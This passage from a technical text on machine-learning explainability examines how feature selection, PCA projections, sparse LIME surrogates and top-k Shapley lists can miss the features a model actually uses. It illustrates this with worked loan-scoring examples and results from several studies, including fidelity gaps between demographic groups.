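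Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on artificial data with ten relevant features. Two of these determined the label, and the other eight were random combinations of those two. They varied the number of cases from 125 to 2,000 and the number of features from 125 to 4,000. Boruta found all ten relevant features in 20 of the 30 settings. On leukaemia data with 38 patients and 3,051 genes, it selected nearly all the genes that earlier studies had identified, along with several new ones.

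The benchmark dataset Madelon has twenty relevant features and several hundred irrelevant ones. Five of the twenty are the coordinates of a point, and the other fifteen are weighted sums of those coordinates. None of the twenty is strongly relevant, because the other nineteen determine its value. Many different sets of five are enough to predict the label. If a model trained on all twenty spreads its weight among them, any particular set of five is an arbitrary description of the model.

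Boruta would list all twenty, which avoids the arbitrary choice. But it trains its own forests and never queries the classifier whose predictions need explaining, so it can list features that the classifier ignores. The full list is a reasonable set of candidates for what the classifier might use, unless the classifier has learned to use an irrelevant feature because of a coincidence in its training data.

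### A model that follows the wrong feature

A constructed example shows the difference with two features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label always equals x1, and x2 equals x1 in 95% of cases. The model outputs 1 when 0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2 is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| x1 (same as the label) | x2 | Share of cases | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
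| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 |

The model's output equals x2 in every row. Changing x1 never changes the decision, because x1's 0.4 is too little to reach the threshold alone and x2's 0.6 is enough without x1.

Anyone selecting features for accuracy will choose x1, because it predicts the label perfectly and x2 cannot improve on that. In Kohavi and John's terms, x1 is strongly relevant to the label and x2 is only weakly relevant. The minimal-optimal set therefore contains only x1, even though the model's decisions depend only on x2.

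The explanation "the model follows x1" still seems accurate because it matches the model's output in 95% of cases. The other 5% are the cases where the model gets the label wrong. A person with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 receives the wrong decision, and the explanation attributes it to x1, even though x1 = 1 supports a decision in her favour.

The fill-in rule affects whether a sufficiency test would detect the error. If the evaluator keeps x1 and draws values of x2 that are consistent with it, the prediction stays the same 90.5% of the time on average. If the evaluator draws x2 at random, the prediction stays the same half the time, no better than if the explanation named no features. Deleting x1 doesn't change the decision under any fill-in rule.

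Whether an explanation needs to include x1 depends on which output it explains. The feature x1 adds 0.4 to the score but doesn't affect the yes/no decision, so omitting it would make an explanation of the score incomplete.

A well-trained model would not normally look like this, since a learning algorithm with plenty of data would find that x1 predicts better. With little data it might not: in a training set of 20 cases, there is a 36% chance that x1 and x2 match in every case. The data then provide no basis for preferring either feature, so the choice depends on details of the learning algorithm.

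One remedy is to select features that predict the model's output instead of the label. This works in the example because x2 predicts the output perfectly and x1 does not. In general, if the model is deterministic and every combination of feature values is possible, the features strongly relevant to the output are exactly those that affect it. A weakly relevant feature need not affect the output. For example, x1 is weakly relevant because it predicts the output 95% of the time, so an all-relevant search such as Boruta would probably include it even though the model does not use it. If x1 and x2 always agreed, as income and low debt do in the town, neither would be strongly relevant and the remedy would fail completely.

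### Features that matter rarely or only in combination

Selection can leave out features that a model uses because they affect few cases, as well as because they are redundant. Suppose a lender's model declines every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, and one applicant in 200 has one. In a test set of 1,000 with five such applicants, removing the bankruptcy feature can change at most five decisions. Some of those applicants would have been declined for other reasons, so the measured loss of accuracy may be only two or three cases. Someone who keeps only features with a clear effect on accuracy will drop bankruptcy, even though it is the entire reason for the model's decision on applicants who have one.

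Kohavi and John give an example in which the loss is larger. The label is "yes" if X3 is "yes", or if X1 and X2 are both "yes", and all eight combinations are equally common. Their learning algorithm can only produce rules that join features with "and". Its best rule uses X3 alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features makes it worse, so X3 alone is the only optimal choice. A more flexible model that learned the full rule would use all three features. In one case out of eight, X3 is "no" and the label is "yes" because of X1 and X2, which the selection has dropped.

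The "best" features therefore also depend on the learning algorithm used to select them. If a data scientist selects features with a simple algorithm and then uses them to explain a complex model, the selection can leave out features that the simple algorithm could not use.

Features that matter only in combination are a particular problem for filters that score one feature at a time. The simulations by Nilsson and colleagues included such features. In the basic pattern, the label y is +1 or −1, and x1 is random noise unrelated to y, so x1 alone is useless for predicting it. A second feature, x2, equals y − x1 plus a little more noise. Adding x1 to x2 cancels the large random part and leaves y plus a little noise. By direct calculation, the best guess from x2 alone is right about 62% of the time, while the best guess from the sum is right about 84% of the time.

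A quarter of the relevant features in the simulations were of the same kind as x1. The Bayes classifier needs these features, but a filter based on correlation with the label cannot detect them with any amount of data. Any good model of these data would also use them, so an explanation based on such a filter would leave out half of what the model needs.

Mnich and Rudnicki propose testing features in groups. For each feature, they calculate how much information it adds about the label when combined with every set of one, two or more other features, and compare the largest gain with what chance would produce. This method can detect features like x1, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. They note that researchers can examine all pairs and triplets in genetic data, but larger groups are practical only when there are fewer features.

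Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, prove that any ranking of feature subsets by their lowest achievable error can occur for some distribution, provided that adding features never increases that error. Without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing the best subset of a given size therefore requires checking every subset of that size. For four features out of 2,500, that is about 1.6 trillion subsets. In practice people use heuristics, which may miss combinations of features that a neural network has learned.

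### Selecting features before training

The problem changes when people select the features first and then train the model they will use on those features. In the example with x1 and x2, a model trained on x1 alone would classify every case correctly, and "the model follows x1" would be a completely faithful explanation of it. That explanation would still be wrong about the original model, which follows x2.

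If a lender keeps using the larger model but explains its decisions with the smaller one, the smaller model serves as a surrogate. The lender then has to check how well it imitates the larger model.

Wang, Doumard and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations as a New Metric for Feature Selection*, compared explanations with and without feature selection on 145 datasets. They measured changes in how features were ranked and how much influence each had. They propose considering these changes alongside accuracy and the share of features kept when choosing a selection method. ReliefF, a filter method, generally had the best average results, but the best method varied between datasets.

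Kohavi and John point out that the original Relief algorithm tends to keep redundant features, which may be one reason for ReliefF's good result. If ReliefF does the same, a model trained on its selection would have access to more of the features that the full model used. However, Mnich and Rudnicki write that ReliefF is biased against weak and correlated features. Small changes in an explanation are good evidence that the smaller model resembles the larger one, but they are not a reason to think that either explanation is faithful.

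### Agreement between explanation methods

People also hope that removing correlated features will make different explanation methods agree. If two features carry the same information, LIME may highlight one and SHAP the other, and both explanations may be reasonable. Keeping only one of the two features in the model gives the explanations fewer ways to differ.

Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues tested this idea in *I Choose You* (2025) on classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. They used six selection methods to choose ten features, trained a random forest and a neural network on them, and compared LIME's top five features with SHAP's. One score counted how many features the two lists shared. A stricter score counted matches in order from the top, stopping at the first mismatch. Both scores required LIME and SHAP to agree on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

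Dietz and colleagues began with artificial data containing five informative features and up to 50 extra ones. When the extra features were also informative, choosing ten features at random gave the highest ordered agreement of any method but made the classifier much less accurate. They suspect that a random choice often includes one useful feature and nine poor ones, so LIME and SHAP easily agree on which comes first. Because a bad selection can raise agreement, agreement is an unreliable sign of quality.

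The other results depended on the type of extra feature. When the extra features were exact duplicates, LIME and SHAP overlapped most after a method that groups correlated features and keeps one from each group. A filter that scores features one at a time did worse than no selection, because it can fill its list with copies of the best feature. When the extra features were pure noise, the grouping method was one of the worst. Noise features correlate with nothing, so each forms its own group and may be kept.

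On three real datasets the gains were mostly small. In one, reducing about 70 features to ten raised the agreement only slightly for most selection methods. The method that raised it most for the neural network also lowered the classifier's performance by about 5%. In another dataset, LIME and SHAP already agreed well without selection, and some selection methods made the ordered agreement worse.

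Dietz and colleagues also show that a correlated feature is not always redundant. They generated two highly correlated inputs, one linear and one exponential, and trained models to predict their sum. The mean squared error of a linear regression was zero with both inputs, 0.53 with only the first, and 69.8 with only the second. For a random forest, the corresponding errors were 0.56, 0.60 and 0.62. The effect of omitting the same feature can therefore differ greatly between models.

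### A self-explaining model with fewer inputs

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence about fidelity. Its system, XSEC, is a neural network that produces an explanation together with each prediction rather than afterwards. During training, XSEC learns masks that each keep some features and blank out the rest, and prototypes that represent typical patterns for each class. It classifies an input by comparing masked versions of it with the prototypes. The explanation gives the most weight to features in the masks that produced the closest matches.

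To test how XSEC copes with many features, researchers trained it to sort malicious Windows programs into families using 100, 200 or 500 features. They chose the features with ANOVA, a filter that checks each feature separately for differences in its average between classes. Accuracy rose from 94.79% with 100 features to 95.62% with 200 and 96.36% with 500, but the explanations had better fidelity with fewer features, as measured by keeping, transplanting or randomising the top features.

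A loss of about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy raises the error rate from 3.6% to 5.2%, which is over 40% more mistakes. Whether a better explanation justifies the extra mistakes depends on how harmful those mistakes are.

It is also not clear that the number of features caused the improvement. XSEC had 10 prototypes per class with 100 features, 20 with 200 and 50 with 500. In a separate test on the same malware data, Shreekumar and colleagues found that fidelity was highest with 10 prototypes and fell with more. The extra prototypes could therefore account for some or all of the difference. Testing each version with the same number of prototypes would help settle this.

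Shreekumar and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features before training XSEC, for a practical reason that doesn't depend on the fidelity scores. An explanation that covers a tenth of the features names 10 of them in the smallest version and 50 in the largest. The two are about equally concise by the paper's measure of sparsity, but the one that names 10 is much easier to read.

### Choosing features that people understand

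Features can be selected for understandability as well as accuracy, since a short explanation is of little use if the reader doesn't know what the features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale, in which people rate their understanding of a feature, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. They converted the ratings to a penalty from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest).

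They applied it to two public datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on predicting whether a person smokes from medical measurements. A standard selection method picked the ten best features for prediction. They then trained one model on the five of these with the lowest cost and, for comparison, another on the five best features regardless of cost.

| Dataset and model | Balanced accuracy, five best | Balanced accuracy, five most understandable of ten | Mean cost, five best | Mean cost, five most understandable of ten |
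|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, fell by at most 1.5 points and in one case rose slightly. For smoking, the usual selection gave gender, age, triglycerides and two liver enzymes, ALT and GTP. The other selection kept gender and age but replaced the rest with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol.

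The accuracies are so close because many sets of features predict these labels about equally well. Choosing the readable features therefore loses little accuracy, but accuracy is also a poor guide to which features a model uses. For one person in the smoking data, the explanation from the usual decision tree mentions a GTP level of 127, although GTP is the least important of that tree's five features. The explanation from the more understandable tree mentions a waist of 98 instead. Each explanation describes its own tree, so swapping them would make both false, though they would still look correct.

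The ratings are rather uncertain. Rossberg and colleagues kept only 54 of 163 responses after removing incomplete and very fast ones. Each feature had about 14 ratings on average, and these varied widely. The hardest feature in the medical data was "hearing (left)", probably because respondents did not know its scale. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better. Some of the explanations are still awkward, such as one that refers to a customer's payment method not being an electronic check.

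### Principal components and other projections

A projection reduces the number of inputs by combining features rather than choosing among them. Principal component analysis, the most common method, replaces the features with new variables called components, each a weighted sum of all the original features. The first component captures as much of the variation in the data as a single weighted sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. A data scientist then keeps the first few components and trains a model on them.

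An explanation in terms of five components is short, but each component may involve hundreds of features, so a reader learns little from it. Someone has to carry the attributions back to the original features. This is simple for a linear model. If the model gives component j the weight b_j, and feature i has the weight w_ij in that component, then the model's overall weight on feature i is

weight of feature i = Σ_j w_ij · b_j

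For other models, the evaluator can treat the projection and the classifier as a single model: change an original feature, project the altered input, and record the change in output. This gives attributions for the original features directly but loses the saving in computation from having fewer inputs.

Liu and Barnard (2021), in *Fast derivation of Shapley based feature importances through feature extraction methods*, used a faster method. They worked with simulated samples of graphene oxide, a nanomaterial, and predicted an energy level that affects how it conducts electricity. Their model predicted a number rather than a class, but the method is the same for both. They reduced the features (390 in one dataset) to 50 components, trained a model on the components, and calculated importances from the components' Shapley values. They then divided each component's importance among the original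 features according to their weights in that component.

Liu and Barnard tested the result by using the carried-back importances to select original features, then comparing this selection with one based on a model trained on all the original features. Beyond about 42 features, models trained on the two selections performed almost equally well on that dataset, even though fewer than half of the features were the same. Liu and Barnard attribute this to correlation, since the top ten features in one list had an average correlation of 0.79 with the top ten in the other. Either list works for predicting the energy level, but they can't both be right about what one particular model used. Liu and Barnard also say that the method is less practical for fewer than 20 features, the range that matters most for explanations people read.

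Ignoring signs when converting component weights back to feature weights can hide which feature a model uses. In the example with x1 and x2, the components are the sum and difference of the two features, each divided by √2. A model that follows x2 gives the sum a weight of 0.71 and the difference a weight of −0.71. Converting these weights back with their signs gives x1 a weight of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and x2 a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If only the sizes of these contributions are added, x1 also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and appears to matter as much as x2.

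The second loss occurs when the data scientist drops a component. The sum accounts for 95% of the variation in x1 and x2, so she would probably keep it and discard the difference. The sum is the same whether x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 or x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so a model trained on it must treat those two cases alike. Carrying its attributions back to the original features gives x1 and x2 equal credit, which is correct for the new model but doesn't show the original model's reliance on x2.

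Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which draw two-dimensional maps of complex data, have no fixed weights linking position to the original features, because that relation varies across the map. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates the relation separately around each point. It fits a linear approximation to the point's neighbours and uses it to calculate how strongly each feature influences the point's position and how much the map stretches or shrinks its surroundings. The approximation requires the projection to be smooth near the point. FADEx explains only a case's position on the map. If a classifier is trained on the map's coordinates, tracing its prediction back to the original features also requires working out how the label depends on position.

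## Linear approximations limited to a few features

A linear surrogate is fitted to the model's outputs instead of the label, so it avoids the main weakness of selecting features for accuracy. But a short surrogate can still omit features that the model relies on, either because the model uses more features than the limit allows or because a weighted sum can't represent their effect.

### How LIME works

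Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out LIME's default procedure for data in tables. With a limit of K features added, it runs as follows:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins. The default is four, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. Create many altered inputs. For each feature, pick a bin at random and then draw a value from that bin.
3. Run the model on every altered input and record its output.
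4. Note which features of each altered input are still in the same bin as in the original. These yes/no answers are the surrogate's features.
5. Weight the altered inputs by closeness. An input with m features outside their original bins gets the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls.
6. Choose K of the yes/no features.
7. Fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs using only those K features, and report its weights.

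LIME minimises the locally weighted squared error defined earlier, L, plus a complexity penalty, Ω:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, g the surrogate and π the weighting from step 5. A strict limit of K features means that the penalty Ω is zero for surrogates with up to K features and infinite for those with more. Finding the exact minimum could require trying every set of K features, so people use shortcuts in step 6. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the loss most. Another shortcut is to fit a surrogate with all the features and keep the K features with the largest weights. The lasso path penalizes the total size of the weights. This penalty starts high enough to make every weight zero, then falls until K weights are nonzero.

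With enough altered inputs, the three shortcuts should choose the same features in the tabular version. LIME changes each feature independently, so no feature can serve as a proxy for another, and every feature has the same chance of staying in its bin. With few altered inputs, chance correlations can make the choices differ. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's weights are reliable above a certain number of altered inputs, which grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

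LIME changes features independently, so it can also separate features that always go together in the data, such as income and low debt in the town described earlier. It does this by testing invented applicants who have one without the other.

### How much of the loan score a few features capture

The loan model's score is a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate with all five features reproduces it exactly. A shorter surrogate keeps the features with the largest weights and replaces each of the others with its average contribution. With three features, the best surrogate is 1 + 4A + 2B + 2C, where the 1 is the average points from a stable job and savings.

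The usual measure of fit is the share of the score's variance that the surrogate captures. A yes/no feature with weight w that half of applicants have contributes w²/4 to the variance. The five contributions are 4, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, for a total of 6.5. The last column of the table shows how often the surrogate's decision matches the model's when both use a threshold of 6.

| Number of features | Features in the surrogate | Share of score variance | Matching decisions |
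|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income | 0.615 | 28 of 32 |
| 2 | + low debt | 0.769 | 28 of 32 |
| 3 | + credit history | 0.923 | 30 of 32 |
| 4 | + stable job | 0.962 | 30 of 32 |
| 5 | + savings | 1 | 32 of 32 |

Dropping the last features loses little fidelity because a feature's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its weight. Savings account for a tenth of the points but only 1/26 of the variance. If a model instead used 2,500 independent features with equal weights, any five would capture only 0.2% of the variance.

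A surrogate with a small average loss can still predict individual decisions wrongly. An applicant with income, a stable job and savings, but neither low debt nor a long credit history, scores exactly 6 and gets the loan. The three-feature surrogate omits both features that secured the approval, gives this applicant 5 points and predicts a refusal.

Dropping features is riskier when a model uses them in combination. Suppose the lender stops giving separate points for a stable job and savings, and instead gives 4 points to applicants who have exactly one of the two. The best linear surrogate then gives both features a weight of zero. A surrogate that uses only income, low debt and credit history captures 60% of the variance, and adding the other two features does not improve it. Yet gaining or losing savings changes every applicant's score by 4 points, as much as income does.

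This rule is contrived, but interactions between features make linear explanations less accurate more generally. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on 2,000 artificial models whose correct explanations could be calculated. Some parts of these models depended on one feature and others on several at once. All five methods made larger errors as the interactions became more numerous and involved more features. The test was fairly lenient, because if a model combined two features, a method only had to get the sum of their contributions right.

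Carmichael and Scheirer also ranked the methods by how well they predicted the outputs of models trained on real data and by how well they recovered the features' contributions. The two rankings matched closely for some models and only weakly for others. Each ranking covered at most five methods, so the correlations are rough, but they fit the argument that a surrogate can predict a model's output well without describing how the model produced it.

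### When LIME misses a feature the model uses

Some of LIME's omissions come from its procedure and would occur even without a limit on the number of features. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME without a complexity penalty. They proved that if the model is linear and the sample is large, each LIME weight is close to the model's weight on that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the bandwidth and on where the input lies in its bin. This factor can be positive, negative or zero. Features the model ignores get a weight close to zero.

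In one test, Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignored. LIME correctly gave those eight features weights near zero. But it gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model relies on both equally. An explanation limited to one feature would name only x₁. When they reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the weight on x₂ disappeared.

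The weight disappears because LIME compares altered inputs inside the original bin with those outside it. At certain bandwidths, the feature's weighted average is the same in both groups, so a linear model's average output is the same too. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input value of 0.5 falls in a bin that runs from 0 to about 0.67. By the paper's formula, LIME gives this feature zero weight at a bandwidth of about 0.69, however heavily the model relies on it. At nearby bandwidths the weight is small, so a limit on the number of features would probably exclude this one.

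In their paper on tabular LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that weights can also cancel in the default version, and that LIME produces misleading artefacts when it explains decision trees. A one-feature example shows how binning can mislead. Suppose a model approves a loan for everyone whose income is above a cut-off and ignores everything else. The cut-off lies in the second-lowest quarter of incomes, and half the values that LIME draws from that quarter are above it. An applicant in that quarter earns just enough to get the loan.

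The model approves 50% of altered inputs in the applicant's quarter. In the other three quarters it approves 0%, 100% and 100%, an average of 67%. LIME therefore gives the applicant's income a weight of about −0.17, which counts it as evidence against the approval, even though the approval depended only on income. If two thirds of the altered inputs in the applicant's quarter were above the cut-off, the weight would be zero.

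Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the model's. In the loan example, the best one-feature surrogate, 3 + 4A, gives Applicant 1 a score of 7, while the model gives 10.

### Requiring the surrogate to match the explained output

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require an exact match at that input. They convert each feature into yes/no indicators, such as "income in the top quarter", and code them as +1 or −1. An explanation is a list of weights w that meets two conditions:

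at most k weights are nonzero, and w · x = f(x)

They call the second condition anchoring. The constant term counts towards k. In one example, a borrower's interest rate of 8% splits into −3 percentage points for low debt and +11 for a short credit history.

They judge explanations by two errors. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over altered inputs z. The sufficiency error measures how far the model's output changes among altered inputs that have the same weighted sum as the original. For a classifier, this is the sufficiency error defined earlier, unless different combinations of weights give the same sum. A parameter σ controls how close the altered inputs are to the original. Each indicator changes with a probability of 50% at σ = 0 and about 27% at σ = 1.

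Koriche and colleagues prove that, for any anchored explanation with at most k weights,

sufficiency error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

An anchored surrogate outputs f(x) on every altered input with the same weighted sum as the original, so its errors on these inputs are exactly the changes that the sufficiency error measures. These errors are part of the total fidelity error. The inputs make up at least a fraction 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k of all altered inputs, since this is the chance that all k indicators stay the same. Dividing the total fidelity error by that fraction gives the bound.

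The one-word explanation "income" disagrees with the loan model on 12.5% of applicants. With k = 1 and σ = 0, the factor is 2, so the bound limits the sufficiency error for Applicant 1 to 25%; the actual error is 18.75%. For five weights, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3, so the guarantee is much stronger for small changes. The bound works in only one direction, because an explanation with a low sufficiency error can still approximate the model poorly elsewhere.

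#### An exact method and a fast one

Minimising the sufficiency error directly is extremely hard for neural networks because it requires searching over sets of features and, for each set, counting over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error on a sample, in two ways.

The exact method is mixed-integer programming. Each indicator has an on/off switch, at most k switches can be on, and a solver searches for the best weights until it can prove that no others do better. The search can take exponential time. The fast method, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the whole output in the constant term. At each step, it adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest set of weights that satisfies both conditions.

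With five weights and σ = 1, the fast method is guaranteed only to keep its fidelity error within about 500 times the optimum, plus a small tolerance. But in the experiments, its average error was at most 6% above the exact method's.

#### Results on 16 datasets

Koriche and colleagues trained a neural network on each of 16 public datasets and explained 160 predictions, ten per dataset. They used five weights, 5,000 altered inputs and σ = 1. They also computed a dense lower bound on the fidelity error by relaxing the limit on the number of weights. No anchored five-weight explanation within their range of permitted weights can have a lower error, and possibly none can reach the bound.

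| Dataset | Indicators | Fidelity error, exact method | Fidelity error, LIME | Dense lower bound | Sufficiency error, exact method | Sufficiency error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.124 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
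| Musk | 644 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

Limiting the linear surrogate to five weights loses almost no fidelity on Medical Charges, which has only three original features. The loss may be large on Nomao. A surrogate that ignored the input and always output 0, halfway between the two classes, would have a fidelity error of 0.25 on that dataset, and the five-weight surrogate's error of 0.224 is only slightly lower. The errors on Medical Charges and Cancer Drug Response can't be compared with those on the other datasets, because the models for these two predict numbers rather than classes.

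The solver proved its answer optimal for every prediction on datasets with up to 69 indicators, but for only two of the 60 predictions on larger datasets, where it usually reached its 120-second time limit. The fast method never averaged more than 0.15 seconds, although it ran on a graphics processor and the solver did not.

LIME failed to match the model's output at the explained input in all 160 tasks. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap exceeded 1. The paper describes this as more than the distance between the classes, but that distance is 2, because the classes are coded −1 and +1. A gap above 1 towards the other class still means the surrogate predicts the wrong class for the input it explains.

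Even so, LIME often had the lower fidelity error. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the missing anchor, and LIME's advantage was indeed largest where its gap was largest. The loan model shows that an anchored surrogate can match the model's output and still give a feature the wrong weight. The best surrogate that uses only income and gives Applicant 1 the correct score of 10 is 3 + 7A. It credits income with 7 points instead of 4 because income absorbs the points from the omitted features.

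On sufficiency, LIME did worse than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on Medical Charges. At the median, its error was 1.3 times the exact method's. On four datasets tested with several sample sizes, LIME did worse with 100,000 altered inputs than both anchored methods did with 100.

Apart from ties between sums, the sufficiency error depends only on which features an explanation names, so LIME must often have named less suitable ones. A likely reason is that it also names features that count against the prediction. For example, an applicant who lacks income but has everything else scores exactly 6. An unanchored one-feature surrogate names the lack of income, because income has the largest effect, but holding that feature fixed preserves the approval only 1 time in 16. An anchored surrogate names low debt, which preserves the approval 9 times in 16 when held fixed. But the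 lack of income is arguably more informative about how the model treated this applicant, so a higher sufficiency error does not always mean a worse explanation.

The experiments have other limits. Results varied widely between the ten predictions for each dataset. Altering the inputs changes each indicator independently, so a person's income can fall into two brackets at once or into none. Five weights may also cover fewer than five features, since one weight may be the constant and several may describe different ranges of the same feature.

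### Text and language models

For text, the features are usually words, and LIME deletes words instead of drawing values from bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for the resulting weights and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. It leaves more complex models to future work.

The same approach can explain a language model's answer. The features are then passages in the prompt, and the output is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Passages often work in combination, which a linear surrogate can hide. Suppose that an answer depends on two passages, and that the evaluator deletes each at random half the time:

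| What the answer requires | Best linear surrogate | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | −0.25 + 0.5 P₁ + 0.5 P₂ | 0.667 |
| Either passage | 0.25 + 0.5 P₁ + 0.5 P₂ | 0.667 |

P₁ and P₂ are 1 when the corresponding passage is present and 0 when it is absent. The linear approximation has the same weights and fits equally well whether either passage will do or the answer needs both. Only the constant differs. An explanation that may name only one passage is sufficient in the first case but not in the second, and a reader who sees only the weights cannot tell the two cases apart.

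Adding products of features to the surrogate would fix this, because P₁ × P₂ represents "both passages" exactly. Koriche and colleagues suggest such an extension. Both of their algorithms would still run, but their analysis of the fast one would not directly apply. The number of candidate features would also grow quickly, since 1,000 passages form 499,500 pairs.

### Who bears the loss

Average fidelity can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose a lender adds 3 points to an applicant's score for a good foreign credit record, which only 1 applicant in 40 has. The foreign record adds about 0.22 to the variance of the score, while savings, worth only 1 point, add 0.25. A surrogate fitted to the whole population would drop the foreign record first, and nearly all of the resulting error would fall on recent immigrants.

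*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang et al., 2022) measured differences in fidelity between demographic groups on four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity was how often an explanation's prediction matched the model's. When LIME explained a neural network trained on the bar exam data, the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, agreement for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The differences were much smaller on the other two datasets, and when the model was a logistic regression, which is already close to linear.

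Using fewer features often widened the differences in fidelity between groups. In the intensive-care data, the gap between men and women grew as LIME and SHAP used fewer features. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up to the model's output for everyone. For surrogates of the whole model, the gap rose and fell inconsistently as the number of features changed.

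Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. Fitting LIME's surrogate a second time, with more weight on the altered inputs it had got wrong, reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit a decision-tree surrogate did not help consistently, and in one case made the gap much larger.

They also retrained two of the neural networks to treat groups more equally. For a decision-tree surrogate on the bar exam data, the average difference in agreement between racial groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the difference in ROC-AUC did not fall. It was 5.8 points before retraining and 7.0 after.

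In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested the features each explanation named rather than a surrogate's predictions. They kept each explanation's top five features fixed, added a little noise to the others, and measured how much the model's probability changed. The change differed significantly in size between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, compared with about two expected by chance. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Only one involved LIME, which had shown large gaps in the other study. The different measure and datasets may explain this contrast.

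Dai and colleagues also found that the number of features with non-negligible attributions differed between groups in 11 of 36 combinations. They do not consider this unfair in itself, because a model may use more features for one group. They warn that giving everyone equally short explanations could then substantially reduce fidelity for that group.

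## Reporting only the highest-ranked features

LIME drops features while it fits its surrogate, but people who use SHAP usually shorten the list of features only after computing an attribution for every feature. How much the short list leaves out depends on how the attributions add up.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley introduced his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and a fill-in rule supplies the rest. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

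φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The difference on the right is the change in average output when feature i becomes known as well as the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the sum is the average over orders described earlier.

In any one order, the changes lead step by step from the average output, when no feature is known, to the model's output for this input, when all are known. The attributions therefore add up:

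φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − average output

We can check this with the loan score, which averages 5. A "yes" on income adds 4 points, a "no" adds 0, and the average is 2, so learning the answer raises or lowers the expected score by 2, whatever else is known. The other features work the same way.

| Feature | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, income | +2 | +2 |
| B, low debt | +1 | −1 |
| C, long credit history | +1 | +1 |
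| D, stable job | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| E, savings | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **+5** | **+1** |
| **Average + total** | **10** | **6** |

A list of only income and low debt covers 3 of the 5 points that separate Applicant 1 from the average. The choice of features to show matters more for Applicant 2. Showing only those in the applicant's favour gives +3 and suggests a score of 8, two points above the threshold, but the true score is 6, exactly at the threshold. Sorting by absolute size brings back low debt, but the top three features then suggest a score of 7, which is still one point too high.

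The omitted features can have a larger total attribution than the reported ones. If ten features have attributions of 0.5 each and another 2,490 have 0.01 each, the top ten add up to 5 and the rest to 24.9.

### How software shortens the list

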